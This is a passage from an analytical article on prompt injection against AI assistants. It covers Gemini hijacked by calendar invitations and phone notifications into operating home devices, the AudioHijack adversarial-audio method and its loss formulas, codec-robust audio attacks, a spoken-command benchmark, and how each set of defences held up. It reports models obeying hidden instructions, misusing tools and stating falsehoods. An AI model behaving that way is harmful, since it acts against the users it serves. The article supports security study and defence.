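| Automatic app invocation | A worm that spreads through contacts | Critical | Medium |

The physical effects took place in a flat in Tel Aviv. According to WIRED, the lights went out, the boiler came on and the shutters over four windows rolled up. The researchers believe these were the first attacks on a generative AI system to have physical consequences.

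The researchers demonstrated some of the 14 scenarios better than others. They inferred the phishing scenario from their spam demonstration, in which Gemini showed the user a link chosen by the attacker. For the worm, they only described what an attacker could do with stolen contacts. For disinformation, they relied on an earlier demonstration by Rehberger. They ran their tests on their own accounts and published videos but no success rates, so the work shows that the attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed.

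### Scoring the open window

The ratings combine an attack's impact with its likelihood, using a method that Nassi and colleagues adapted from a car security standard.

The impact score is the worst of four ratings, for financial loss, disruption, safety and privacy. Opening the windows causes no direct financial loss and is easy to reverse, but a burglar could climb in, which makes the safety impact "severe". Someone could also photograph the resident at home, and the researchers rated this loss of privacy "critical", so the overall impact is critical.

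For likelihood, the method gives six factors a score from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks, and averages them.

| Factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (laptop or phone) | 1 (cluster of graphics processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (computing graduate) | 1 (AI specialist) |
| Opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (victim's email address) | 0 (details of Google's defences) |
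| Preparation | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User's part | 2 (a common request) | 2 (a common request) |

likelihood before = (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

likelihood after = (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

A score of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", and one from 0.6 up to 1.2 as "unlikely". A grid then combines the likelihood and impact ratings, so a critical impact gives a critical risk if it is very likely and a medium risk if it is unlikely.

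The improvement depends on a narrow margin. One more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33, which counts as "moderately likely" and would move the risk to high on the grid. None of the six factors measures how often Gemini obeys a hidden instruction, so an attack that worked once in 50 attempts could get the same score as one that worked every time.

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, but in their text they place ten of the 14 scenarios in that range, which is 71%. The 73% would fit 11 out of 15, and their table has 15 entries because it lists the Zoom attack twice, once by invitation and once by email. The difference is small, and the share reflects which attacks the researchers chose to study more than the dangers a typical user faces.

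The "after" scores are also untested estimates, and they assume five defences working together. The assistant would keep its agents' contexts separate and use only one agent per request. Simple rules would look for signs of attempts to call an agent, and the user would have to confirm any action the assistant took after reading outside material. The assistant would also work out its response with and without that material and ask the user if the two differed. This comparison would expose the attack, because a request for the day's events should never open a window. It would also interrupt legitimate requests that depend on the calendar, such as turning on the heating an hour before the first meeting.

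### Google's layers

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025) sets out a plan with six main parts, which act at different points between the arrival of the hidden text and the finished action. Nassi and colleagues say that these defences were either missing or ineffective at the time of their study.

The first is adversarial training, which Google used to make its Gemini 2.5 models ignore instructions inside the material they read.

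Content classifiers are separate models that examine emails and files for malicious instructions. Gemini can leave out an email they flag and answer from the others. If everything is suspect, it gives no answer. Google has published neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate for these classifiers. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that ran 41,824 attacks against 19 language models, found that safety classifiers designed for chat worked poorly on instructions hidden in an agent's surroundings. Google built its classifiers for hidden instructions and trained them on real examples, so they may do better.

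Google also surrounds the outside material with reminders that the model should do what the user asked and ignore any other instructions. *INFUSE* tested a similar defence, which it calls instructional hardening. This was the most effective single defence in its tests, although the effect on the models' usefulness varied. *INFUSE* also found that more capable models were not necessarily more resistant.

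A web address can contain stolen information, and loading an image from that address is enough to send the information to whoever runs the site. Gemini therefore does not display images from outside addresses found in the material it reads. It also checks links against Google's list of unsafe sites and removes suspicious ones from its answers.

Gemini asks for the user's approval before taking some risky actions. In Google's example, a user wants to clear Saturday's calendar, and Gemini lists the three events it would delete and waits for approval. The last layer is a notice that tells the user when Google has blocked an attack and links to an explanation. It appears only when another layer has worked, and it can't undo a successful attack.

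In response to the invitation attacks, Google extended confirmations to actions that involve Workspace data, several apps or connected devices. It also improved its classifiers and link checks, then reran the researchers' attacks along with many variations. In its statement, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", although the attacks had operated real appliances on video.

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on", and explains why Google keeps both learned and fixed defences. When a new attack appears, staff can quickly change the settings for confirmations, link rules and limits on combining tools, while a classifier needs new training data. Google tests each improvement by running simulated attacks with and without it, but Gavish gives no results.

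### How the defences held up against adaptive attacks

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, describes its own tests in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The laboratory uses automated red teaming, in which a program repeatedly attacks Gemini and adapts its attacks to the defence in place.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) lists the defences the laboratory tried. Three change the model's input. The developer can add examples of how to respond to an attack, mark the outside text so that it stands out (spotlighting), or paraphrase that text in the hope of breaking a carefully worded instruction. The other three are checks: a classifier looks for attacks, a perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and self-reflection has the model review its own response.

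Several of these defences significantly reduced the success rate of static attacks, which stay the same whatever the defence. Spotlighting and self-reflection looked good at first but became much less effective once the attacks adapted to them. Google DeepMind concluded that relying on static tests gives a false sense of security. Nasr and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they broke 12 published defences.

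Google DeepMind also used its red-teaming program to generate successful attacks, then trained Gemini to ignore them and finish the user's task. This lowered the attack success rate. The laboratory says the training did not noticeably harm Gemini's performance on ordinary tasks, but that no model is immune.

The attacks used in this training tried to obtain sensitive information, so the result does not measure how often a calendar invitation could open a window. Even a low success rate matters when an attack is easy to repeat. If a malicious invitation worked 1% of the time and an attacker sent it to 1,000 people, it would work on about ten of them unless another defence stopped it. Nassi and colleagues point out that sending an invitation to more people takes hardly any extra effort.

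### Notifications and mistaken consent

Or Yair, of the security firm SafeBreach, soon got past the new defences. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes attacks through phone notifications. On Android, Gemini can read notifications aloud, and their text then enters its context just as a meeting title does. An attacker can use any app that produces notifications, including WhatsApp, Slack and the phone's text-messaging app.

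Some of the harm did not require Gemini to use a tool. The hidden text could make it announce a fake message from the victim's manager. The attacker did not need to know the names of the victim's contacts, because Gemini could take a name from the other notifications. People tend to have notifications read aloud when they can't look at the phone, such as while driving, so they are unlikely to check the message.

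Google's defences stopped the old way of operating devices. When Yair hid an instruction telling Gemini to open a window after the user's next reply, Gemini refused every time. But it opened the window if it had first asked the user and the user had said yes. Yair concluded that Google's software compared the user's last reply with Gemini's last output to decide whether the user had agreed.

Yair then found ways to make users believe they were answering a harmless question while the software treated their answer as permission for the attacker's action. SafeBreach calls this Fake Context Alignment. It worked with windows, lights and a boiler, and Yair also used a hidden notification to start a Zoom call that streamed the victim's video. Google's link check did not prevent the call because it approved a reputable address that then led elsewhere. For this demonstration, Yair simulated the website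 on the test phone.

The new method also changed Gemini's long-term memory, which the team's earlier delayed instructions had failed to do. Gemini saved a false name for the user and, in another test, scheduled a task to read the user's recent messages every evening. Because the memory belongs to the Google account, a false entry can also affect Gemini on the victim's other devices. The attacker did not need the user to click anything, unlike the advertisers who used "Summarize with AI" links.

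Yair's success casts doubt on the low likelihood scores in the earlier paper. Nassi and colleagues assumed that an attacker would need a cluster of graphics processors to get past the defences, but Yair describes working by trial and error with ordinary messages. Scoring equipment at 3 instead of 1 would raise the average for the open window from 1.17 to 1.5, and the risk from medium to high. The estimate therefore depends heavily on guesses about the attacker, though Yair's success does not refute it, because Google had not adopted exactly the combination of defences scored in the paper.

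SafeBreach reported the attacks to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped them. SafeBreach published the details on 3 June 2026. The Hacker News reports that the fix runs on Google's servers, so users did not have to install anything. Users who want more protection can disconnect Gemini's Utilities app or withdraw its permission to read notifications, but they then lose the feature. Neither SafeBreach nor Google has published an adaptive test of the improved classifier.

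There is no evidence that anyone used the notification attacks against real victims. Wen told WIRED in August 2025 that no malicious hackers had exploited the invitation attacks, and called real prompt injections "exceedingly rare". Wen's statement is some evidence, because Google can search its own records for such attacks, but a search can easily miss attacks that Google's classifiers also miss. Attackers have also had the published details since Wen made the statement.

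### What a spoken "yes" can prove

A person who says "yes" aloud agrees only to what they heard being asked. The notification attack worked because the software matched that answer to a different question. As with the backdoored recogniser, checking who was speaking would not have helped.

Google regards confirmation as a necessary safeguard. Wen told WIRED that some things "should not be fully automated" and that users should be "in the loop". In a passage that Willison quotes, *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) calls for explicit confirmation before critical or irreversible actions, such as large payments or changes to security settings. The passage also requires an agent to distinguish its user's instructions reliably from all other input. Yair's attack exploited a failure to do this, because the user said "yes" to a question that the attacker had supplied.

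The researchers also want assistants to ask for confirmation, particularly when they have just read outside material. But Nassi and colleagues don't think users should be mainly responsible for stopping attacks, since most are not security experts. For this reason, they left their proposed countdown with a cancel button out of their risk estimates and recommend it only as a last resort. After the second round of attacks, SafeBreach goes further and calls the current architecture flawed, because an attacker only has to look legitimate enough as long as one model receives both the system's instructions and everyone else's text. SafeBreach therefore wants developers to track everything an assistant outputs, including what the user does not notice.

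Google's *Secondary User Verification*, its guidance for makers of smart-home devices, says that a yes-or-no question is not recommended for security devices and that a PIN is ideal. A request for a PIN warns the user that something important is about to happen, and an attacker cannot use a casual "yes" in place of the PIN. But a correct PIN does not prove that the user knows which action it will authorise. If the attacker controls the explanation, the user may give the PIN believing that it authorises something else.

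The confirmation would be stronger evidence of the user's consent if ordinary software wrote it instead of the language model. The software could put the action and device from the pending command into a fixed sentence, such as "Open the living room windows?", then speak and display it with nothing from the model before or after. It could also require the user to repeat the action instead of saying "yes". An attacker might still persuade someone to approve the action, but could no longer hide what it was.

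Confirmation questions are tiresome, and people who hear too many of them stop paying attention, since nearly all are about actions they requested. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that human involvement may be unavoidable in some cases, because even a perfect model can't know what a person wants when the request is ambiguous. It suggests asking more questions at the start of a task and learning the user's preferences, as a new human assistant would. That would reduce interruptions, but the stored preferences would need protection, because an attacker who changed them might be able to make the assistant act without asking the user.

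A developer can also reserve confirmations for actions with serious consequences. Google's example for device makers turns on three lights without any check, which is reasonable. Before opening a window or streaming video, the assistant should ask the user a clear question on a screen, and if the user is driving, it can wait until the car has stopped.

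## AudioHijack: hidden instructions for audio-language models

The invitations that hijacked Gemini contained written instructions, which anyone could have read by opening them. An audio-language model can also receive instructions in a form that people can neither read nor hear as words. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, altered recordings so that such models gave a response the attacker had chosen, whatever the user asked. The team, from Zhejiang University and two universities in Singapore, calls the attack AudioHijack and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. (The lead author, Meng Chen, is not the Chen behind Devil's Whisper.)

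The victim gives an assistant a recording and asks for something harmless, such as a transcript of a meeting or the name of a song. The attacker has altered the recording but cannot see or change the request. The recording could be an online video, another participant's voice in a meeting, or a file that an agent fetched from the web. This is indirect prompt injection through sound, and it is a white-box attack because the attacker needs the model's parameters.

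The simplest method would be to mix a spoken order into the recording, but the user would hear it, and some models do not follow spoken orders. Chen and colleagues instead used adversarial audio to control the model's output, as earlier attacks did with speech recognisers. If x is the host recording, x′ the altered version, u the user's request and t the attacker's chosen response, the task is to

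minimise loss(f(x′, u), t), with x′ close to x

The loss is low when the model f gives every piece of t a high probability. The control has to be precise because these probabilities multiply. If the model gives each of ten pieces a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of only 35%. At 99% per piece, the probability of the whole response is 90%.

Sometimes the chosen response is harmful in itself, as when the model wrongly replies that the recording is empty. In other cases, it is a sentence agreeing to search the web or send an email. Because the model's own words influence what it produces next, it then tends to call the tool as though the user had asked.

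### Gradients through audio tokens

To calculate how to change the recording, the attacker has to work backwards from the response to the sound. Nine of the 13 models in the study pass the sound to the language model as continuous values, so the usual method works. The other four convert at least part of it into audio tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of sounds. For each moment, the model computes a vector e and picks the entry whose own vector c is nearest:

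token = the k for which |e − cₖ| is smallest

A tiny change in the sound usually leaves the same codebook entry nearest, so the tokeniser's output does not change and the gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner got past a similar obstacle by calculating each step as if MP3 compression left the audio unchanged. That shortcut does not work here because the vector entering the tokeniser and the one the language model receives have different lengths.

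Chen and colleagues replaced the hard choice with a set of weights, using a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. In its standard form, entry k gets the weight

wₖ = exp((−|e − cₖ| + gₖ) / τ) / sum over all j of exp((−|e − cⱼ| + gⱼ) / τ)

where each g is a random number and τ, the temperature, controls how evenly the weight spreads. Suppose there are two entries, at distances 1 and 2, and both random numbers are zero. At a temperature of 1, the nearer entry gets 73% of the weight and the other 27%. At a temperature of 10, the split is about 52% to 48%. Both weights now shift a little whenever the sound does, so there is a gradient to follow. The optimisation still uses the single chosen token when it computes the model's response, which keeps the result realistic, and uses the weights only on the way back.

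### One recording for every request

An alteration optimised for one request often fails with another, because the model's response also depends on the user's words. Chen and colleagues therefore optimised each recording over many requests at once:

response loss = average, over training requests u, of loss(f(x′, u), t)

Attacks that had to work in many rooms used the same idea, with a set of simulated echoes in place of the requests.

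The researchers also noticed that failed attacks received less of the model's attention. When a language model predicts the next piece of text, it gives every earlier piece of its input a weight, and a higher weight means more influence on the prediction. Let W be the total weight on the recording, averaged over the pieces of the chosen response and over all the parts of the model that compute such weights. The attack adds a second loss:

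attention loss = max(κ − W, 0)

This is zero once the recording receives at least a share κ of the attention. Below that, the optimisation changes the sound to draw more of it away from the user's request.

An experiment on Voxtral-Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral, separated the effect of using varied requests from that of the attention loss. Recordings optimised for a single request produced the intended behaviour in only 18% to 65% of trials with new requests, while recordings optimised over many requests did so in more than 77%. The attention loss added 11 to 33 percentage points to the success rate of the single-request attack but only 1 to 14 points to that of the many-request attack, so most of the improvement came from the variety of requests. With only 20 training requests, the success rate was still at least 64% for every kind of misbehaviour.

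### An alteration that resembles an echo

Controlling a whole response normally takes a stronger alteration than changing a short transcript, and simply adding it to the recording produces audible electronic noise. AudioHijack reshapes the recording instead. It cuts the sound into frames of about 0.2 seconds and applies a slightly different artificial echo to each:

altered frame k = xₖ ∗ rₖ

where ∗ again stands for adding echoes. Each pattern rₖ starts as the impulse response of a real room, r₀, and the optimisation then adjusts it. The software blends the frames where they meet and restores the original loudness. A penalty keeps the result close to what the recording would have sounded like in the real room, so the full objective is

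total loss = response loss + α × |x′ − x ∗ r₀| + β × attention loss

where α and β set how much the disguise and the attention count. The echoes that over-the-air attacks have to survive serve here as a disguise.

With this method, the signal-to-noise ratio was between 28.6 and 30.1 dB, and music hid the alteration best. An added alteration with a similar penalty on its strength reached 22 to 27 dB. For speech, a standard computed estimate of perceived quality, which runs up to about 4.5, rose from 2.23 to 3.16. But Chen and colleagues compared each altered recording with a copy of the original that already had the room's echo, so the figures leave out the echo itself, which a person who knew the original might well notice. They used no human listeners, so "imperceptible" in the paper's title is based on calculated measures and the plausible idea that people do not find a slightly echoing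 podcast suspicious.

### 13 models and 13,000 trials

For the main experiment, the researchers chose ten target responses in five categories: claiming to be unable to hear the recording, refusing the request, stating a falsehood, passing on a malicious link and adopting a strange persona. For each model and response, they optimised one 15-second recording on 100 requests and tested it on 100 others, some typed and some spoken. There were 13,000 trials in total. Three language models judged whether each reply showed the intended behaviour.

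Averaged over the 13 models, success rates ranged from 84% to 94% depending on the category. The abstract's range of 79% to 96% is also across kinds of misbehaviour, not across individual models. It includes tool misuse, and both its lowest and highest figures come from tool tests on only three models.

On SpeechGPT, one of the models that use audio tokens, the attack produced the intended behaviour in only 15% to 42% of trials, depending on the category, compared with an average above 90% for the other 12 models. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to SpeechGPT's list of just 1,000 audio tokens. GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, which also use tokens, have more than 16,300 each. With a short list, many slightly different sounds become the same token, so the attacker has fewer ways to steer the model. This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers did not test it by changing the length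 of one model's list. Using a short list as a defence would also have a serious drawback, since it discards detail that the model needs to understand tone, music and background sounds.

VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni were more likely than the other models to state the attacker's falsehood and then correct it.

The host recording has to be long enough to hold the alteration. On Voxtral-Mini, the success rate in every category was at least 75% with ten seconds of sound and at least 63% with 7.5 seconds. The attack works less well in much longer recordings, where more unaltered sound competes for the model's attention. The researchers altered 15 seconds of recordings lasting up to ten minutes, trying to make Google's small Gemma-3n model reply that it could not hear them. The success rate fell from 97% for one-minute recordings to 58% for ten-minute ones. Altering 30 seconds brought it back up to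 89%.

On two graphics cards, the optimisation took 32 minutes for the one-minute recording and 107 minutes for the longest. *Artifact of AudioHijack (IEEE S&P 2026)* (2026), the team's software release, gives a time of three to ten hours for training and testing all 15 responses, including those for tool misuse, on one model. An attacker could rent that much computing power cheaply.

### Searches, downloads and a stolen calendar

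Three of the models can use tools: Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, Voxtral-Mini, and Ultravox, a model built for voice calls. The researchers gave each model web search, a file downloader, a calendar and email. They wrote each target response either as a plain sentence or in the structured format that software reads as a tool call. An attempt counted as a success only if the model called the right tool, in valid syntax, with the attacker's details.

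| Intended action | Form of the response | Ultravox | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | Structured | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Search the web | Sentence | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Download a file | Structured | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Download a file | Sentence | 86% | 78% | 89% |
| Read the calendar, then email it | Sentence | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The last attack needs two steps, because the model cannot write the email until it has seen the calendar. Voxtral-Mini, which scored lower, often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email, and the attack stopped there. Nobody had added this step as a defence, and it would be an unreliable one, since the model still went ahead more often than not. But it shows that asking the user can interrupt an attack even after the model has accepted the instruction.

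### The hosted models of Microsoft and Mistral

Chen and colleagues then sent their recordings to three voice agents hosted by Microsoft Azure and Mistral, whose exact prompt formats they could not see. For each kind of misbehaviour, they used 50 trials that had already succeeded on a model they ran on their own computers.

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
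|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming not to hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Stating a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passing on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopting a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The results range from 14% to 98%, depending largely on how closely the hosted model matched the one used to build the attack. For the first two columns, the researchers had the parameters of a public version of the same model. Voxtral Small has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a different, larger language model, and the attack worked less well on it in every category. Web addresses were especially hard to transfer, probably because a single wrong character makes an address unusable.

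Selecting trials that had worked locally raises these rates, but a real attacker would do the same before publishing a recording. The choice of targets is a more important limit. The researchers did not attack a commercial model from an unrelated family, and they acknowledge that attacks still transfer poorly between families. All the models were small by current standards, the largest having about 24 billion parameters. The results show that publishing a model's parameters can expose the hosted version to attack, but they include no success rate for ChatGPT, Gemini or Siri.

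### Press reports of "inaudible" commands

Unlike DolphinAttack, AudioHijack does not use ultrasound. A listener hears the altered recording, including its echo, but cannot tell that the echo contains an instruction. Press accounts made the two attacks sound more alike than they are. Futurism wrote of "inaudible sounds" that could hijack a smart speaker from a video playing in the background. A subheading in La Nación's *Así funciona AudioHijack, capaz de tomar el control de tu IA* ("This is how AudioHijack works, able to take control of your AI") refers to frequencies that a normal person cannot perceive. The same article later describes the change accurately, comparing it to the natural reverberation of a room.

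Chen and colleagues gave the models the recordings as digital audio and tested no loudspeaker, microphone, phone or smart speaker. In a room, the loudspeaker and the real echoes would change the sound again, which has defeated many attacks on speech recognisers. The assistant would also have to be awake and listening. An over-the-air version may well be possible, but the paper leaves tests on real devices to future work. OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), another AI-generated database entry, nevertheless lists smart speakers among the systems that the researchers had shown they could hijack, and Inc. Russia says it is enough to play ordinary media near a device connected to an assistant.

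Attacks built on open models transfer easily to a hosted copy of the same model but not to Voxtral Small, where only one malicious link in seven got through. Infobae's *Asistentes de voz y chatbots pueden ser manipulados con sonidos invisibles* (2026) ("Voice assistants and chatbots can be manipulated with invisible sounds") therefore overstates the risk when it reports that such attacks transfer easily to commercial systems. A realistic victim is someone who uploads a podcast and asks for a summary, rather than someone who plays it near a voice assistant.

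Chen and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities to both companies. Mistral did not answer IEEE Spectrum's request for comment. Microsoft thanked the researchers but pointed out that they had tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It said developers usually build models into applications and can add further protection with Microsoft's tools and guidance. This difference matters, because an application could refuse to send email without the user's approval. But Microsoft did not name a protection that stops AudioHijack, and it left each developer to add safeguards.

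### Warning examples and self-checks

No defence existed for this attack, so Chen and colleagues adapted several designed for text or for speech recognisers. One was to warn the model by adding an explanation of the attack to the prompt, with examples of a proper response and a hijacked one. On Voxtral-Mini, this lowered the success rate by less than seven percentage points in most categories, but it helped more against false refusals and malicious links. The recordings had not been optimised against the warning, so even an attacker who knew nothing about it would usually have succeeded. Infobae applies the 7% figure to the defences in general, but it applies only to the warning.

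They also asked the model to check its own response against the user's request. This caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless exchanges. The check worked best when the response was plainly malicious. It missed nearly all the false refusals and claims of not hearing, which look like ordinary failures. If a user asks for a summary and the model replies that the recording is empty, the text doesn't show that an attacker caused the reply. Google DeepMind had found that self-reflection seemed effective until attackers adapted to it, but here it did poorly even without such adaptation.

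### Masking tokens and distorting the sound

Another detector works like WaveGuard, by disturbing a recording and measuring how much the result changes. Chen and colleagues hid some of the audio tokens from the model and compared the probabilities for its output before (p) and after (q):

D = sum of p × log(p / q) + sum of q × log(q / p)

D is zero if the probabilities don't change. In a choice between "yes" and "no", D is about 0.02 if masking lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 85%, and about 0.88 if it lowers it to 50%.

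This detector scored a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless recording 71% to 85% of the time, depending on how many tokens it hid. Hiding fewer tokens worked better. At the best setting, with the threshold chosen to make both error rates equal, the detector would miss 21% of attacks and wrongly flag 21% of harmless recordings, which is far too many for everyday use.

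WaveGuard did worse. With each of four distortions, including resampling and quantisation, it rated an attack as more suspicious than a harmless recording less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers think that such distortions leave the echo-like alteration mostly intact. They also had to compare probabilities instead of transcripts, because an audio-language model can word the same answer in different ways. This change may partly explain the poor result, and the test does not show how the original WaveGuard would perform on a speech recogniser.

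### A detector that measures attention

The most successful detector used the fact that a hijacked model gives unusually high weight to the recording and low weight to the user's request, which also helps the attack generalise. For every part of the model that computes attention, the researchers subtracted the weight on the request from the weight on the recording. They reduced these differences to a few numbers and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier had a precision of 0.98 and a recall (true positive rate) of 0.93.

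They then tried an adaptive attack that lowered κ, the minimum attention the optimisation requires, by a third. The attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points, but the detector's recall dropped to 0.69 and its precision to 0.90. The attack therefore escaped detection nearly a third of the time, compared with 7% before. This was a mild test because the attacker changed only one setting. Someone with the classifier could add its score to the loss and optimise against it directly, but the paper reports no result for that.

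This detector needs the model's internal attention weights, so only an organisation that runs the model can use it. An app developer who sends audio to someone else's service normally can't see those weights.

### One hostile recording in 10,000

To estimate how many harmless recordings the detector would flag in ordinary use, we need its false positive rate, which the paper does not give. It can be derived. If the test contains A attacks and H harmless recordings, the detector catches recall × A attacks, and the definition of precision then fixes the number of false alarms:

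false positives = recall × A × (1 − precision) / precision

false positive rate = recall × (A / H) × (1 − precision) / precision

The answer depends on A / H, and neither the paper nor the software release states how many of the test recordings were attacks. With equal numbers, a common choice, A / H is 1 and

false positive rate = 0.93 × 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 1.9%

The rate would be about 0.5% if the test had four harmless recordings for each attack, and about 7.6% if it had four attacks for each harmless recording.

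Now suppose that one recording in 10,000 is hostile. Among a million recordings there are 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless ones. With a false positive rate of 1.9%, the detector catches 93 attacks and wrongly flags about 19,000 harmless recordings:

precision = 93 / (93 + 19,000) ≈ 0.5%

About one warning in 205 would be real. Even with the more favourable rate of 0.5%, it would be only about one in 50.

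For the adaptive attack, a recall of 0.69 and a precision of 0.90 imply a false positive rate of about 7.7%, again assuming equal numbers of hostile and harmless recordings. This is odd because the attacker changes only the hostile recordings. A fixed detector should still flag 1.9% of the harmless ones, so its precision in the test should have fallen only to about 97%. Either the researchers retrained the classifier on the new attacks, or the mix of recordings changed. At a false positive rate of 7.7%, only about one warning in 1,100 would be real if one recording in 10,000 were hostile.

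Whether 19,000 false alarms are too many depends on what a warning does. If it blocks the recording, about one user in 50 loses a legitimate summary. If it only turns off email and downloads while the model processes that recording, hardly anyone who wanted a summary would notice. The detector would then be useful despite its low precision, although it would not stop the model's reply from including a false statement or a malicious link.

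### Does compression remove the alteration?

Messaging apps, video sites and internet calls compress recordings with a codec, a method that discards detail people are unlikely to hear. Adversarial alterations often lie in that detail, so compression has seemed an easy defence. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier attack on an audio-language model failed almost completely after EnCodec, a neural-network codec, compressed the audio.

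Roh and colleagues used EnCodec to build the attack instead. Its encoder E turns a recording into a compact set of numbers, and its decoder D turns these back into sound. The attack changes the numbers and leaves the decoder to produce the altered recording:

x′ = D(E(x) + δ), with every value in δ between −ε and ε

The decoder produces mostly sounds that codecs are designed to preserve. About 88% of the alteration's energy was below 4 kHz, where codecs use most of their data, compared with 70% for an alteration added directly to the sound. The optimisation also passed the recording through another codec, Opus, at randomly chosen data rates. Without that step, attacks on one music task always failed after Opus compression at 32 kilobits per second or less.

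In the test scenarios, a caller tried to get a bank's voice agent to confirm a transfer or disclose a PIN, a job applicant tried to get a favourable verdict from an interview screener, and a musician tried to mislead software that checks uploads. In each case the attacker supplied the recording directly, so these attacks were closer to direct prompt injection than AudioHijack is. No real bank or employer took part. An attack counted as successful if the chosen words appeared in the model's output.

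The table shows the results for the banking scenario, with 50 recordings per model. Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni are both from Alibaba. For comparison, the researchers also optimised an alteration directly in the sound, using the same training against Opus and about the same signal-to-noise ratio.

| Compression | Codec-based attack on Qwen2-Audio | Direct alteration on Qwen2-Audio | Codec-based attack on Qwen2.5-Omni |
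|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, 16 kbps | 10% | 2% | 36% |
| Opus, 64 kbps | 80% | 24% | 76% |
| Opus, 128 kbps | 88% | 26% | 82% |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 74% | 22% | 80% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 88% | 24% | 82% |
| AAC, 128 kbps | 2% | 0% | 66% |

At ordinary data rates, Opus and MP3 hardly reduced the attack, even though the optimisation had not included MP3. AAC, another common format, almost eliminated it on Qwen2-Audio but not on Qwen2.5-Omni. The alteration also survived AAC better in music than in speech, because music's bass covers the frequencies where much of the alteration lies. Re-encoding every upload as AAC would therefore stop some attacks but not others, depending on the model and the recording. Very strong compression stopped more attacks, but it also degrades the speech of honest users.

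The comparison with the direct alteration is not fully convincing, because that attack seems to have been weak to begin with. If compression had defeated it, its success rate should have risen as the compression became lighter, but on Opus the rate was 24% at 64 kbps and only 26% at 192 kbps. Roh and colleagues also write that no earlier attack had shown robustness to codecs. That may be true for audio-language models, but Carlini and Wagner made recordings that withstood MP3 in 2018, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) studied adversarial speech sent over internet calls.

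Anyone listening can hear the alteration that lets the attack work after compression. In the banking recordings, the signal-to-noise ratio averaged about 6 dB, so the alteration had roughly a quarter of the power of the speech. The quality estimate was 1.69, against 3.16 for AudioHijack's speech recordings. Halving the limit ε raised the quality to 2.63 but cut the success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni, without compression, from 82% to 30%. Recordings made for one model did not work on the other two in the study.

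Poor sound may not matter to someone attacking an automated bank line by phone, since no person is listening and phone calls often sound bad anyway. It matters more for a podcast that has to pass as normal. Chen and colleagues did not test whether AudioHijack's quieter alteration survives compression. The alteration's energy follows that of the host recording, which should help, but a video site could still remove the finer adjustments that carry the instruction when it re-encodes the upload.

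## Commands spoken over the user: the AudioAgentSecurity tests

AudioHijack requires the model's parameters and a recording that the user gives to the assistant. A stranger nearby normally has neither, but can speak while the user is talking. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind SUAD) tested whether an assistant that hears both people at once would obey the stranger. On the paper's benchmark, AudioAgentSecurity, Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker's command in 69% of trials.

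### Two commands in the same few seconds

This is a black-box attack. The user has already started the conversation, so the attacker doesn't have to wake the assistant or get past a voice check on the wake phrase. However, the command has to compete with the user's own speech. If u(t) is the user's voice and a(t) the attacker's signal, the assistant receives

mixture(t) = u(t) + λ × a(t)

where λ sets how strong the attacker's signal is.

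The attack works only if the model can make out the second command and then treats it as something it should do. To help the model recognise the command, Liu and colleagues made it louder, evened out its volume and compressed it to fit the time in which the user speaks. They reasoned that people put up with a louder sound if they can't understand it. To get the model to act on the command, they began it with a short phrase that made it seem a legitimate next step. The success rate depended heavily on the phrase, ranging from 20% for the worst of six to 61% for the best.

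The benchmark has three families of signal. The first is inaudible ultrasound, which the microphone turns back into speech, as in DolphinAttack. The second is audible, but people can't easily make out the words because the attacker has whispered the command, scrambled its frequencies or made it sound like noise. The third is speech that the model understands but the user probably doesn't, because it is very fast or in a dialect or foreign language. Whether this disguise works depends on the listener, since a Spanish speaker would understand a command in Spanish.

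### Results for 11 models

Liu and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of instructions, one harmless and one malicious, for eight scenarios that include home control, banking and navigation. In one pair, the user asks for more air conditioning and the attacker wants the burglar alarm switched off. A speech generator produced both voices. The benchmark contains 2,160 attack samples made with ten methods, but the main results probably come from 2,000 samples, 200 per method, since the published success rates are all multiples of half a percentage point.

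The models could call more than 50 simulated tools. The table shows how often each model got the user's task right without an attack, how often the attack succeeded, and how often the model got the user's task right during an attack.

| Model | Tasks right, no attack | Attack success | Tasks right under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
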